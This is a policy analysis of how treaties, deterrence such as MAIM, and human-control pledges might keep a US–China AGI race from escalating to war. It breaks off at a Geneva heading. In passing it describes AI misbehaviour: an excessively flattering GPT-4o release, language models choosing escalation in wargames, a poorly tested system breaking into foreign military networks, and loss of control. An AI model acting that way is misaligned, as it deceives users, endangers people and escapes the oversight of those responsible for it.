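# International agreements to keep an AGI arms race from turning into war

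## What is an AGI arms race, and what kinds of warfare could it turn into?

An AGI arms race is a competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which each competitor hurries mainly because it thinks the others are hurrying. The competitors are companies, most of them American or Chinese, and the governments that supply them, regulate them or want to use what they make. Since at least 2023, researchers and officials have asked whether international agreements could keep such a race from ending in war.

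### AGI and the race for it

AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people or better, though definitions differ. The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, uses a stricter one in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023): a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new and complex problems, about as well as a person or better. The study separates AGI from narrow AI, which has limited purposes, and from superintelligence, which sets its own goals outside human control.

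A system could easily meet the loose definition of AGI but not the strict one. For example, a model might outperform lawyers and programmers at desk work, but its developer might not let it change its own code. A government that had signed a treaty on "AGI" in the strict sense could build that model and claim to be complying. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, one of the experts in the study, saw a trade-off between sophisticated criteria and enforceable ones. He pointed to the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use as a limit that auditors can measure.

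The term "arms race" probably fits AI development only in part. Britain and Germany ran an arms race before 1914, when each justified new battleships by the other's. AI developers also have customers and investors, and would presumably build much of what they do without a foreign rival. But rivalry does appear in the reasons people give for not slowing down. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead allows, because beyond that Chinese projects "will pull ahead". *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, takes that passage as a starting point. An agreement could influence competitors that would slow down if their rivals did, but a promise from Beijing or Washington would not change the motive of a company that is building for revenue.

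### How a conflict grows

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Army, adds a condition from earlier RAND work that the rise must cross a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The participants need not agree on where the threshold lies, or even know that it exists.

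Escalation can be deliberate, as when Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War to win battles. It is inadvertent when a government chooses an act without foreseeing how the other side will take it. In late 1950 General Douglas MacArthur drove his forces towards the Yalu River, on North Korea's border with China, and China entered the Korean War. Later research in Chinese records suggests that Washington had badly misjudged China's threshold for intervening, which was the 38th parallel, much further south. Escalation is accidental when it starts with an act that nobody chose. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The British raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months.

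Threats can deter a government from a step it knows is escalatory, but not from one it believes is harmless. To prevent the second kind of step, the rival has to explain where its own threshold is, which may mean admitting a weakness. Governments can guard against accidents by controlling their own forces better and having a quick way to tell a rival that something was a mistake.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, cautions that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that history has few examples of wars that began without policymakers' authorization. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which war breaks out without anyone choosing it, but it applies less to crises and wars already under way, as in Korea. It also rests on a record in which people made the decisions, so Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*,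 returned to Cold War thinking to examine whether AI raises the risk of inadvertent escalation.

### The question put to 55 experts

The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) is the web page for a study that put 22 questions to 55 experts from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. Question 21 asked how agreements and a governance system could prevent an AGI arms race from "getting out of control and leading to war", whether kinetic, algorithmic, cyber or information war. The project had reason to ask early, because the page estimates that negotiating agreements, designing a system and starting to apply it would take about ten years, and some developers at the time thought AGI could arrive that soon.

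Question 21 received thirteen answers, one of them from ChatGPT. The experts chose which questions to answer, and the project collected some of their views from statements already online, so the answers are a range of opinion, not a poll.

Several respondents wanted new institutions. Irakli Beridze, who worked on AI at a UN research institute on crime and justice, proposed that states open UN negotiations and include the companies, as negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the chemical industry. He expected this to produce a new type of organization, because AGI would keep changing, unlike the materials overseen by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute wanted an IAEA-like body with authority from the UN General Assembly over the weaponization of AGI, and wanted multinational companies to be "100% defensive". An anonymous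 respondent at the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations asked for penalties, early warning systems and crisis management protocols. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for robot soldiers, but thought it would be very difficult to get. He said that a soldier that can set its own sub-goals fights better, but may set sub-goals that are bad for people.

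Others thought the effort hopeless. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, predicted that governments "would sign the treaties and just not obey them", and preferred to lower the chance of war by moving wealth quickly from rich countries to poor ones. A respondent at the Russian Academy of Science attributed competition to human biology. Karl Schroeder, a science fiction author, also saw no way to prevent the race but hoped to steer it so that enough well-behaved AGIs could coordinate and identify the bad ones. David Kelley of AGI Lab answered that having no such governance system would do the most good.

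An anonymous retired official who had worked on AGI risk at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, replied most directly to Goertzel. The official wanted monitoring and enforcement so effective that every party could be fully confident the others were not cheating. That standard is right if cheating once would be decisive, but no arms-control treaty has met it. Most of the difficulty of designing an AGI agreement comes from the gap between that standard and what treaties have achieved.

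None of the thirteen specifically addresses cyberattack or information warfare, although the question names both. The follow-up survey, for The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), was narrower still. More than 220 participants rated several governance models and answered questions on how a UN agency might certify national licences for AGI. The licensing questions concern only "nonmilitary" AGI, so the resulting licensing system is fairly detailed but leaves out the systems most likely to matter in a war. The report also recommends that the UN "address and deter dangerous AGI arms races and information warfare", but does not explain how.

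### Four kinds of warfare

Question 21 lists four kinds of warfare without defining them. The meanings used here are these:

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinetic | Use of physical force, from drones to nuclear weapons | A missile strike on a data centre |
| Algorithmic | Conflict in which rival AI systems act on each other, or are themselves the target, faster than people can follow | Two navies' autonomous drones react to each other's manoeuvres within seconds |
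| Cyber | Attacks through computer networks that steal, disrupt or destroy, whoever or whatever carries them out | Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iranian centrifuges |
| Information | Attempts to change what a rival's public or leaders believe, by true or false messages | The fake video of 2022 in which Ukraine's president told his troops to surrender |

"Algorithmic warfare" is the least settled of these terms. It came into wider use in April 2017, when Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. The team's first task was to provide software that could identify objects in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. In that sense, the term means ordinary warfare in which machine learning helps analyze intelligence. Other writers use it for any fighting in which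 software recommends or chooses targets, including with autonomous weapons, so it overlaps heavily with "kinetic" warfare. The Millennium Project presumably meant something distinct, since it listed the term alongside the other three. A clue to what it meant is a recommendation in the project's follow-up survey that the UN develop protocols for interactions among the AGIs of different countries and corporations. The definition in the table is based on that recommendation.

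One attack can fit more than one of these categories. Suppose a state sends an AI agent into a rival's military network, where the rival is training a model to identify hostile radar tracks for air-defence crews. The agent alters the training data so that the model classifies incoming drones as birds. This is cyber warfare because the attack runs through a network. It is also algorithmic warfare if the agent adapts to the defences faster than anyone can watch, since one AI system is then attacking another. It resembles information warfare because the crews end up believing something false, but it falls outside the definition above because the attacker has corrupted an instrument, not sent a message to the public or its leaders. It becomes kinetic only when the drones arrive or the damaged model leads a crew to fire at an airliner.

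Overlapping categories do no harm in a description, but they matter more in a negotiation, because a state could defend an act under whichever label had the weaker rule. Its rival may not care about labels. Mazarr and colleagues list 15 factors that make an action risky, including a threat to highly sensitive targets such as command and control, and the appearance of a prelude to a wider attack. Even before anyone fired a shot, blinding an air-defence system would probably involve both.

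### What different agreements bind a state to

Once a state consents to a treaty, usually by ratifying it, it has a duty under international law to the other parties to comply, and a serious breach gives them legal grounds to respond. But a binding treaty does not always come with a way to check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing organization that investigates suspected use, while the Biological Weapons Convention is just as binding but has only limited means of enforcement.

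A political commitment, such as the Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, is a public promise without legal force. Governments can make one quickly, without waiting for a parliament to approve it. A government that breaks the promise damages its reputation and may face retaliation. A new government can drop the commitment with an announcement.

Confidence-building measures are hotlines, advance notices and similar steps that make a state's conduct easier to interpret. They are usually voluntary and don't limit its weapons. At most, they oblige a government to share information or answer a call. They offer little protection against a leader who has decided to attack, but are much better suited to the misreadings and accidents described above.

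States have used these instruments more for some of the four kinds of warfare than for others. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared past technologies and found binding treaties for several kinetic ones, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, but at best informal cooperation for non-kinetic ones, such as networked computing. Dumbacher expects AGI to follow the non-kinetic pattern because it is an information technology that does military harm only when someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure, while arms control has relied on tests, quantities and uses that outsiders can see.

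Binding treaties are more common for kinetic weapons than for non-kinetic ones, but there are exceptions. Dumbacher counts autonomous weapons as kinetic, yet the comparison lists only the non-binding Political Declaration for them. Radio spectrum is non-kinetic, yet the Radio Regulations are a binding treaty, though they leave states free to run their military radio as they like. Visibility may explain the pattern better than physical force does. If so, the prospects for an AGI agreement depend partly on whether someone can make chips and training runs visible, a technical question that the history of earlier weapons cannot settle.

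### Who is racing in late 2026

American developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI by some months, though the size of the gap is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, suggests that the gap could be growing to nine months. It gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many tests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, though a recent change in the index accounts for part of the difference. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months and the American advantage in computing power at about 16 to 1. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the gap at six to nine months but the computing advantage at only 7 to 1, so the estimates of hardware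 are much less reliable than those of the lead. In September, Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, reported for the Associated Press that China appeared to be erasing the lead, and quoted an American scholar who called it "narrow and fragile". Qian disagrees, arguing that Chinese models have trailed consistently for a year and that Americans who see China catching up tend to mistake its ambitions and resources for capabilities. Some think the two countries are running different races. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, and his Brookings piece *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese firms as competing instead on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He may well be right about the policymakers, but a Chinese company can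 pursue AGI whatever Beijing's priorities are, and American officials who believe they are in a race will go on acting as if they were.

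## Why would competition over AGI lead to war?

Competition over AGI could lead to war in three ways, although companies and governments have raced to build many technologies without going to war over them. A government could mistake a rival's defensive measures for preparations to attack. It could attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Or developers in a hurry could release a system that does damage abroad, and the victim could mistake it for an attack. How likely each is depends heavily on how much power AGI would bring, and researchers disagree about that.

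### When defence looks like offence

Political scientists call the first problem the security dilemma. One state does something to protect itself. Its rival can't tell whether the purpose is defensive, so it assumes the worst and arms. The first state doesn't realize that it prompted this, and arms further. After a few rounds, each may fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy, so striking early can start to look sensible to people who never wanted a war.

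*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines how the security dilemma and other pressures apply to AGI. It is a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and its contributors disagree with one another. Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because governments can count missiles but can't as easily measure progress in AI, which lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Suppose the US government moved the leading American models into guarded facilities and stopped their developers from publishing results. The aim might be to prevent theft, but to Chinese leaders it would look much like the start of a secret military project. If China responded with a crash programme, US officials would feel that they had been right to lock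 the models up.

Kreps concludes that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, so reaching it quickly could be safer. Her argument assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got, for example from published tests and the amount of compute they use. This is a strong assumption, because a state in a hurry has good reason to hide its progress. Kreps accepts that a state that is open about its progress while its rival isn't may be worse off.

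### Attacking before the balance shifts

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack to stop an attack that seems imminent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so the preventive motive is not enough by itself to cause a war.

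It is not obvious why states would fight, since war is expensive and both sides would do better to agree on roughly the division it would produce. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon attributes preventive war to a commitment problem. A rising state can promise today that it won't exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence. It rates the commitment problem a greater danger than his other main cause of war, which is that states know their own strength and resolve and have reasons to misrepresent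 them.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the problem works. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period. One of them expects to decline. If it fights now, it gets p − c in each period, where p is its chance of winning and c is the cost of war. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most everything, so it gets at most 1 now. By the next period its chance of winning has fallen to q, and the rival has to offer it only what it could get by fighting then, which is q − c. The state values each period at 0.9 of the one before. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the two choices are worth:

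- Fighting now: (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 4.0
- Waiting: 1 + 0.9 × (q − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 + 9 × (q − 0.1)

If q is 0.1, waiting is worth only 1.0, so the declining state does better by fighting, even though its rival was willing to give it everything in the meantime. If q is 0.45, waiting is worth 4.15 and the state stays at peace. Fighting and waiting are worth the same when q is about 0.43.

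An agreement can therefore remove the motive for war without freezing the balance of power, if it keeps the expected shift small enough. It might do this by capping AGI development or by ensuring that both sides gain new capabilities at about the same time. But the margin in this example is only seven percentage points, and the state has to guess how large the shift will be. Suppose its leaders think AGI will probably leave q at 0.5 but see a one-in-five chance that it will cut q to 0.1. Their expected q is then 0.42, a drop of eight points, so they fight.

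If the losses from war, c, are above 0.4, fighting is worth less than the 1.0 the state can get by waiting, even if it gets nothing afterwards. War with a nuclear-armed rival would probably bring losses at least that large. Attacks that risk smaller losses, such as sabotage through computer networks, remain tempting, though they are less likely to settle anything. The example also assumes that a war fixes the division for good, but a rival can rebuild a wrecked data centre.

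### Haste

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger. He pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Their reports on new models described outside testing that lasted days or weeks, while two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed a model's release for many months. Brundage grants that better procedures explain some of the difference but doubts that they explain all of it, because developers still released models with faults they could easily have found, including a version of GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it.

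Brundage expects the competitive pressure that produced a flattering chatbot to reach armed forces too, once caution means falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were losing to a rival. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A poorly tested system might break into a foreign military network while doing an unrelated task, or two automated defences might react to each other before their commanders understood what was happening. The affected government would then have to judge whether it was under attack, possibly with very little evidence.

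*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the choice between speed and safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own safety level alone.

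With a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the danger, and in these cases so do fewer teams. Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities raises it. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting safety, and it runs a greater risk of disaster if it does win. A team that knows it is barely ahead has to cut safety until its closest rival no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. Where enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own,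 but neither is ever safer than knowing nothing.

This seems to contradict Kreps, who wants rivals to see more of each other's progress. But Kreps fears that a government will imagine a threat that isn't there, while Armstrong and colleagues describe what happens when everyone correctly sees that the race is close. The teams in their paper also cannot bargain, although the paper suggests that an agreement could move them away from the dangerous equilibrium. Inspectors under such an agreement would do best to report whether each side was following the safety rules and reveal as little as possible about who was ahead.

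### Would AGI bring a decisive advantage?

A preventive war makes sense only if the declining state expects to lose a great deal. Fearon, who explained this motive in a 1995 article, doubts that a state with nuclear weapons would lose that much because of AGI. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, he argues that such a state can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army, so invading it is dangerous even for a much richer or more advanced state. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against conquest.

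AGI could undo nuclear deterrence only by making it possible to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or to stop all of them from arriving. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or send them by sea. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that missile defences could not stop.

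Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) argued in *Beyond MAD?* that the threat of mutual nuclear destruction would not be enough to keep the peace, because a state with AGI could wreck a rival's economy or spread malicious code through its power grids without invading. Fearon argues that a nuclear state can respond to any kind of coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war until the other side backs off. This response is believable after a nationwide blackout, but much less believable during a slow economic decline, in which no single loss is worth a nuclear threat.

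Other sceptics think the shift would be too gradual to provoke an attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, with nobody sure how large a lead is or how long it will last. Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought that armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. China might even be content to let the Americans build AGI first and then copy them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) counters that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do all the research on their successors, a process it calls an "intelligence recursion". *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten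 times as fast, a decade's worth would take one year.

Fearon's sceptical argument is the stronger one because it doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve. But Mueller warns that a government could still attack because it wrongly believes its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but concedes that companies looking for investment have every reason to exaggerate it and are much more vocal on the subject than the government.

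### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. They assume that a state racing alone towards superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so its rivals will try to stop it. They are also able to, because spies can get into AI companies fairly easily and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. A government that understands this should expect its rivals to disable any bid for dominance, and so should not make one.

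Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff, devices and offices.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

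They want rivals to discuss this ladder in advance so that nobody misreads a step, and to improve their cyberattacks so that missiles are seldom needed. They want large data centres built far from cities. They propose an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles to keep both sides vulnerable.

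Critics object that MAIM has no clear red line. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear explosion, by contrast, is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, compares the proposal with the established conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. It concludes that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national power cut, while a company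 can hand its research over to AI gradually, and two governments could easily disagree about whether the handover was complete.

The project may also be hard to find, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that frontier training still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and hot to hide underground easily. Their reply is reasonable as long as training stays concentrated, but it is weaker if a developer spreads its work over many sites and keeps copies of its models elsewhere. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

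The most important objection for a peace agreement is that sabotage could itself start a war. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarize them, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state might strike too early on bad intelligence. They add that the threat may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is self-defence against a bid for dominance, which is the real aggression. They also argue that a state that raced anyway would be slowed by having to spend heavily on protection, and that a series of small steps would give it time to reconsider.

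Calling a preventive attack self-defence probably won't persuade the victim, or many lawyers. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually isn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends covert attacks as a milder option, partly because training runs are unpredictable, so an attack can pass for an ordinary fault. But if the target government blames a software bug, the attack won't serve as a warning. The government could also mistake a real fault for an attack and retaliate.

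### Should an agreement forbid attacks on data centres?

Governments could promise each other not to attack data centres. India and Pakistan signed a similar pledge for their nuclear installations in 1988, and they exchange lists of the protected sites every January.

A promise alone would not solve the commitment problem. In the worked example, it would not change q. It would only require the declining state to give up its means of acting, and that state would be most tempted to break its word just as its rival seemed about to pull far ahead. Tolerating sabotage avoids this, but each side would then have to accept attacks on buildings that may also serve hospitals and banks, and guess each time how far the attacker meant to go.

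A conditional pledge would probably work better than either. Each party would declare its large data centres, accept inspections and keep to a limit on AGI development. In return, the others would promise not to sabotage or bomb the declared sites. The promise would not cover a site that a party concealed or used to break the limit. The parties would still need some way to decide when a party had done so, or the exception would become an excuse for attack. Brundage similarly distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a coalition's threat of force against a state that has violated well-defined standards. Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to this position than their ladder suggests. They want attackers to spare data centres that only run consumer services, and they see the threat of sabotage partly as a way to make rivals accept inspections.

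A conditional pledge should leave out espionage, since no government would believe another's promise to stop spying. It would also have to define how far each side may protect its own sites. Guards, better network security and spare capacity elsewhere threaten nobody. But if one side buried a frontier data centre, a rival could reasonably suspect it of preparing to break the limit and withstand the response. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that such a facility would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so the other parties would probably have a few years to notice it and object.

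## How could agreements limit AI in the use of nuclear and conventional force?

Agreements could reserve some decisions for people, or they could ban or restrict particular weapons. The only limit the United States and China have put in writing so far covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

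### Where AI enters the use of force

Militaries use software to help judge whether a satellite or radar signal is a missile. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. AI could prevent some of these errors by comparing more sensors. But developers have no data from real nuclear attacks to train it on, and an officer may find it harder to overrule a system that is nearly always right. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten or fifteen minutes, which leaves little time to check a warning, so a government could launch its own missiles in response to a false alarm.

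Targeting software searches images and intercepted signals and proposes what to hit. A mistake can widen a war if the target belongs to a country that isn't fighting, or matters more to the enemy than the attacker realizes. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American software listed its launchers as conventional targets and the United States struck them, Chinese leaders could see the strike as an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces.

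An autonomous weapon also carries out the attack. Once someone activates it, it selects and engages targets by itself, using its sensors and a stored description of what to look for. Its operator may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous in this sense if a person selects and engages the targets. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI. In a crisis, an autonomous armed drone that misread a patrol boat's manoeuvre could fire the first shot.

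States could also use AI in nuclear command and control, the people and equipment that prepare, authorize and transmit a launch order. The Soviet Union partly automated its own with Perimeter, a system that could let a small crew launch a retaliatory strike if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. AI seems more likely to be used for advice, summarizing the situation and ranking the options. This is still risky because language models have often chosen to escalate in wargame experiments.

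Errors in early warning or nuclear command would have the worst consequences, but autonomous weapons are probably more likely to start a fight, because armed forces will have many more of them and will operate them close to a rival's forces.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's account of the meeting included the same point. This is the clearest limit on military AI that the United States and China have both accepted. It is a political commitment with no inspections or definition of "human control", and Biden left office two months later.

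Both leaders gave up little by making the statement, since neither would want a machine to launch nuclear weapons without him. It is still useful, because each side could otherwise suspect the other of building an automatic retaliation system and feel it needed one too.

The main weakness of the statement is that it covers only the final decision. Suppose an AI system warns a president that 200 missiles are on their way and that he has six minutes to respond. If he orders a launch, a human has controlled the decision, but almost all his information came from the AI. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further by committing the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. A new agreement could adopt the word "informing" and define it, for instance by requiring officers to confirm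 any warning with a second, independent type of sensor before it reaches the president. It could also ban conventional strikes on nuclear forces unless a person has reviewed the strikes first.

### The Shenzhen understanding

On 19 November 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes:

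- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI)
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that AI should stay under human control, which is compatible with all three of Bessent's versions and with much weaker ones. So it is reasonable to believe the leaders discussed the subject and agreed on something general, but nobody outside the two governments can say what either side thinks it promised.

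The differences between the versions matter most for weapons that have to act quickly. Many warships carry a radar-guided gun, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. Suppose a missile skims the waves at 900 metres per second and comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away. It will hit the ship in about 28 seconds, and it will cross the last 1.5 kilometres, where the gun has to stop it, in less than two seconds. The captain may have time to order the crew to defend the ship, but not to approve each burst of fire.

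Under the first version, the gun is illegitimate if each burst counts as a military decision, and no navy would accept that. If the captain counts as involved because he switched the gun on, then an officer who sends a drone to hunt for tanks over a whole province for a day is also involved in every attack it makes, and the rule forbids almost nothing.

The second version allows the gun, because shooting down one missile is not a major action. But a commander may learn only afterwards how major an action was. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. Britain was an ally and the war went on as before, but the same shot at a Russian aircraft could have caused an international crisis. The second version also seems to allow ten thousand drones to attack one vehicle each,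 if nobody counts the attacks as a single action.

The third version is the weakest because it applies only when an operation begins. A general could personally order an invasion and leave every later decision to machines.

A better rule would depend on the target, which a commander can specify in advance. It might allow automatic fire at incoming missiles, shells and drones within a set area and for a set time, but require a person to approve firing at anything with people aboard or at another country's territory. Even this rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery mistook it for a missile. An agreement would also need standards for testing and for identifying friendly and civilian aircraft.

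A person's approval doesn't guarantee a sound decision either. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. An Iranian commander said the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. That shot would satisfy all three of Bessent's versions. The value of human control depends on whether the person has enough time and information to say no.

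Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their adversaries. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain with people. He also thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. The two governments could start by having their officers work through cases such as the ship's gun together and write down which ones their leaders' understanding allows. They would at least discover where they disagree. Checking compliance would remain difficult, because no one can tell from a target's wreckage whether a person approved the shot.

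### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023 and published the final text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. It is much more detailed than anything from Lima or Shenzhen. States that endorse it say that they should:

- review the legality of AI weapons
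- have senior officials oversee uses with high consequences
- train the people who rely on the systems
- test each system for a clearly defined purpose
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy doesn't require a person to approve an attack. Its first version called for human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

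The declaration would probably reduce accidents if armed forces followed it, because poorly tested software and badly trained operators cause many of them. The Patriot crew's mistake is one example. But a government can endorse the declaration without giving up any weapon, and rivals can't see how well that government tests its systems. Most of the states that have endorsed it are friendly with one another, so it does little to reassure the countries most likely to fight each other.

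The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) were an attempt to include more countries. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, signed a short call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about as many states endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action" that included human control over nuclear use, but China did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign principles on matters such as human responsibility, chains of command and testing, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

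So support fell as the texts became more specific, even though none was binding. Nine months after A Coruña, Trump and Xi apparently agreed on a principle close to one their governments had declined to sign there. They may prefer to exchange promises only with their main rival, and they may also prefer not to write them down.

### What the states decided in Geneva

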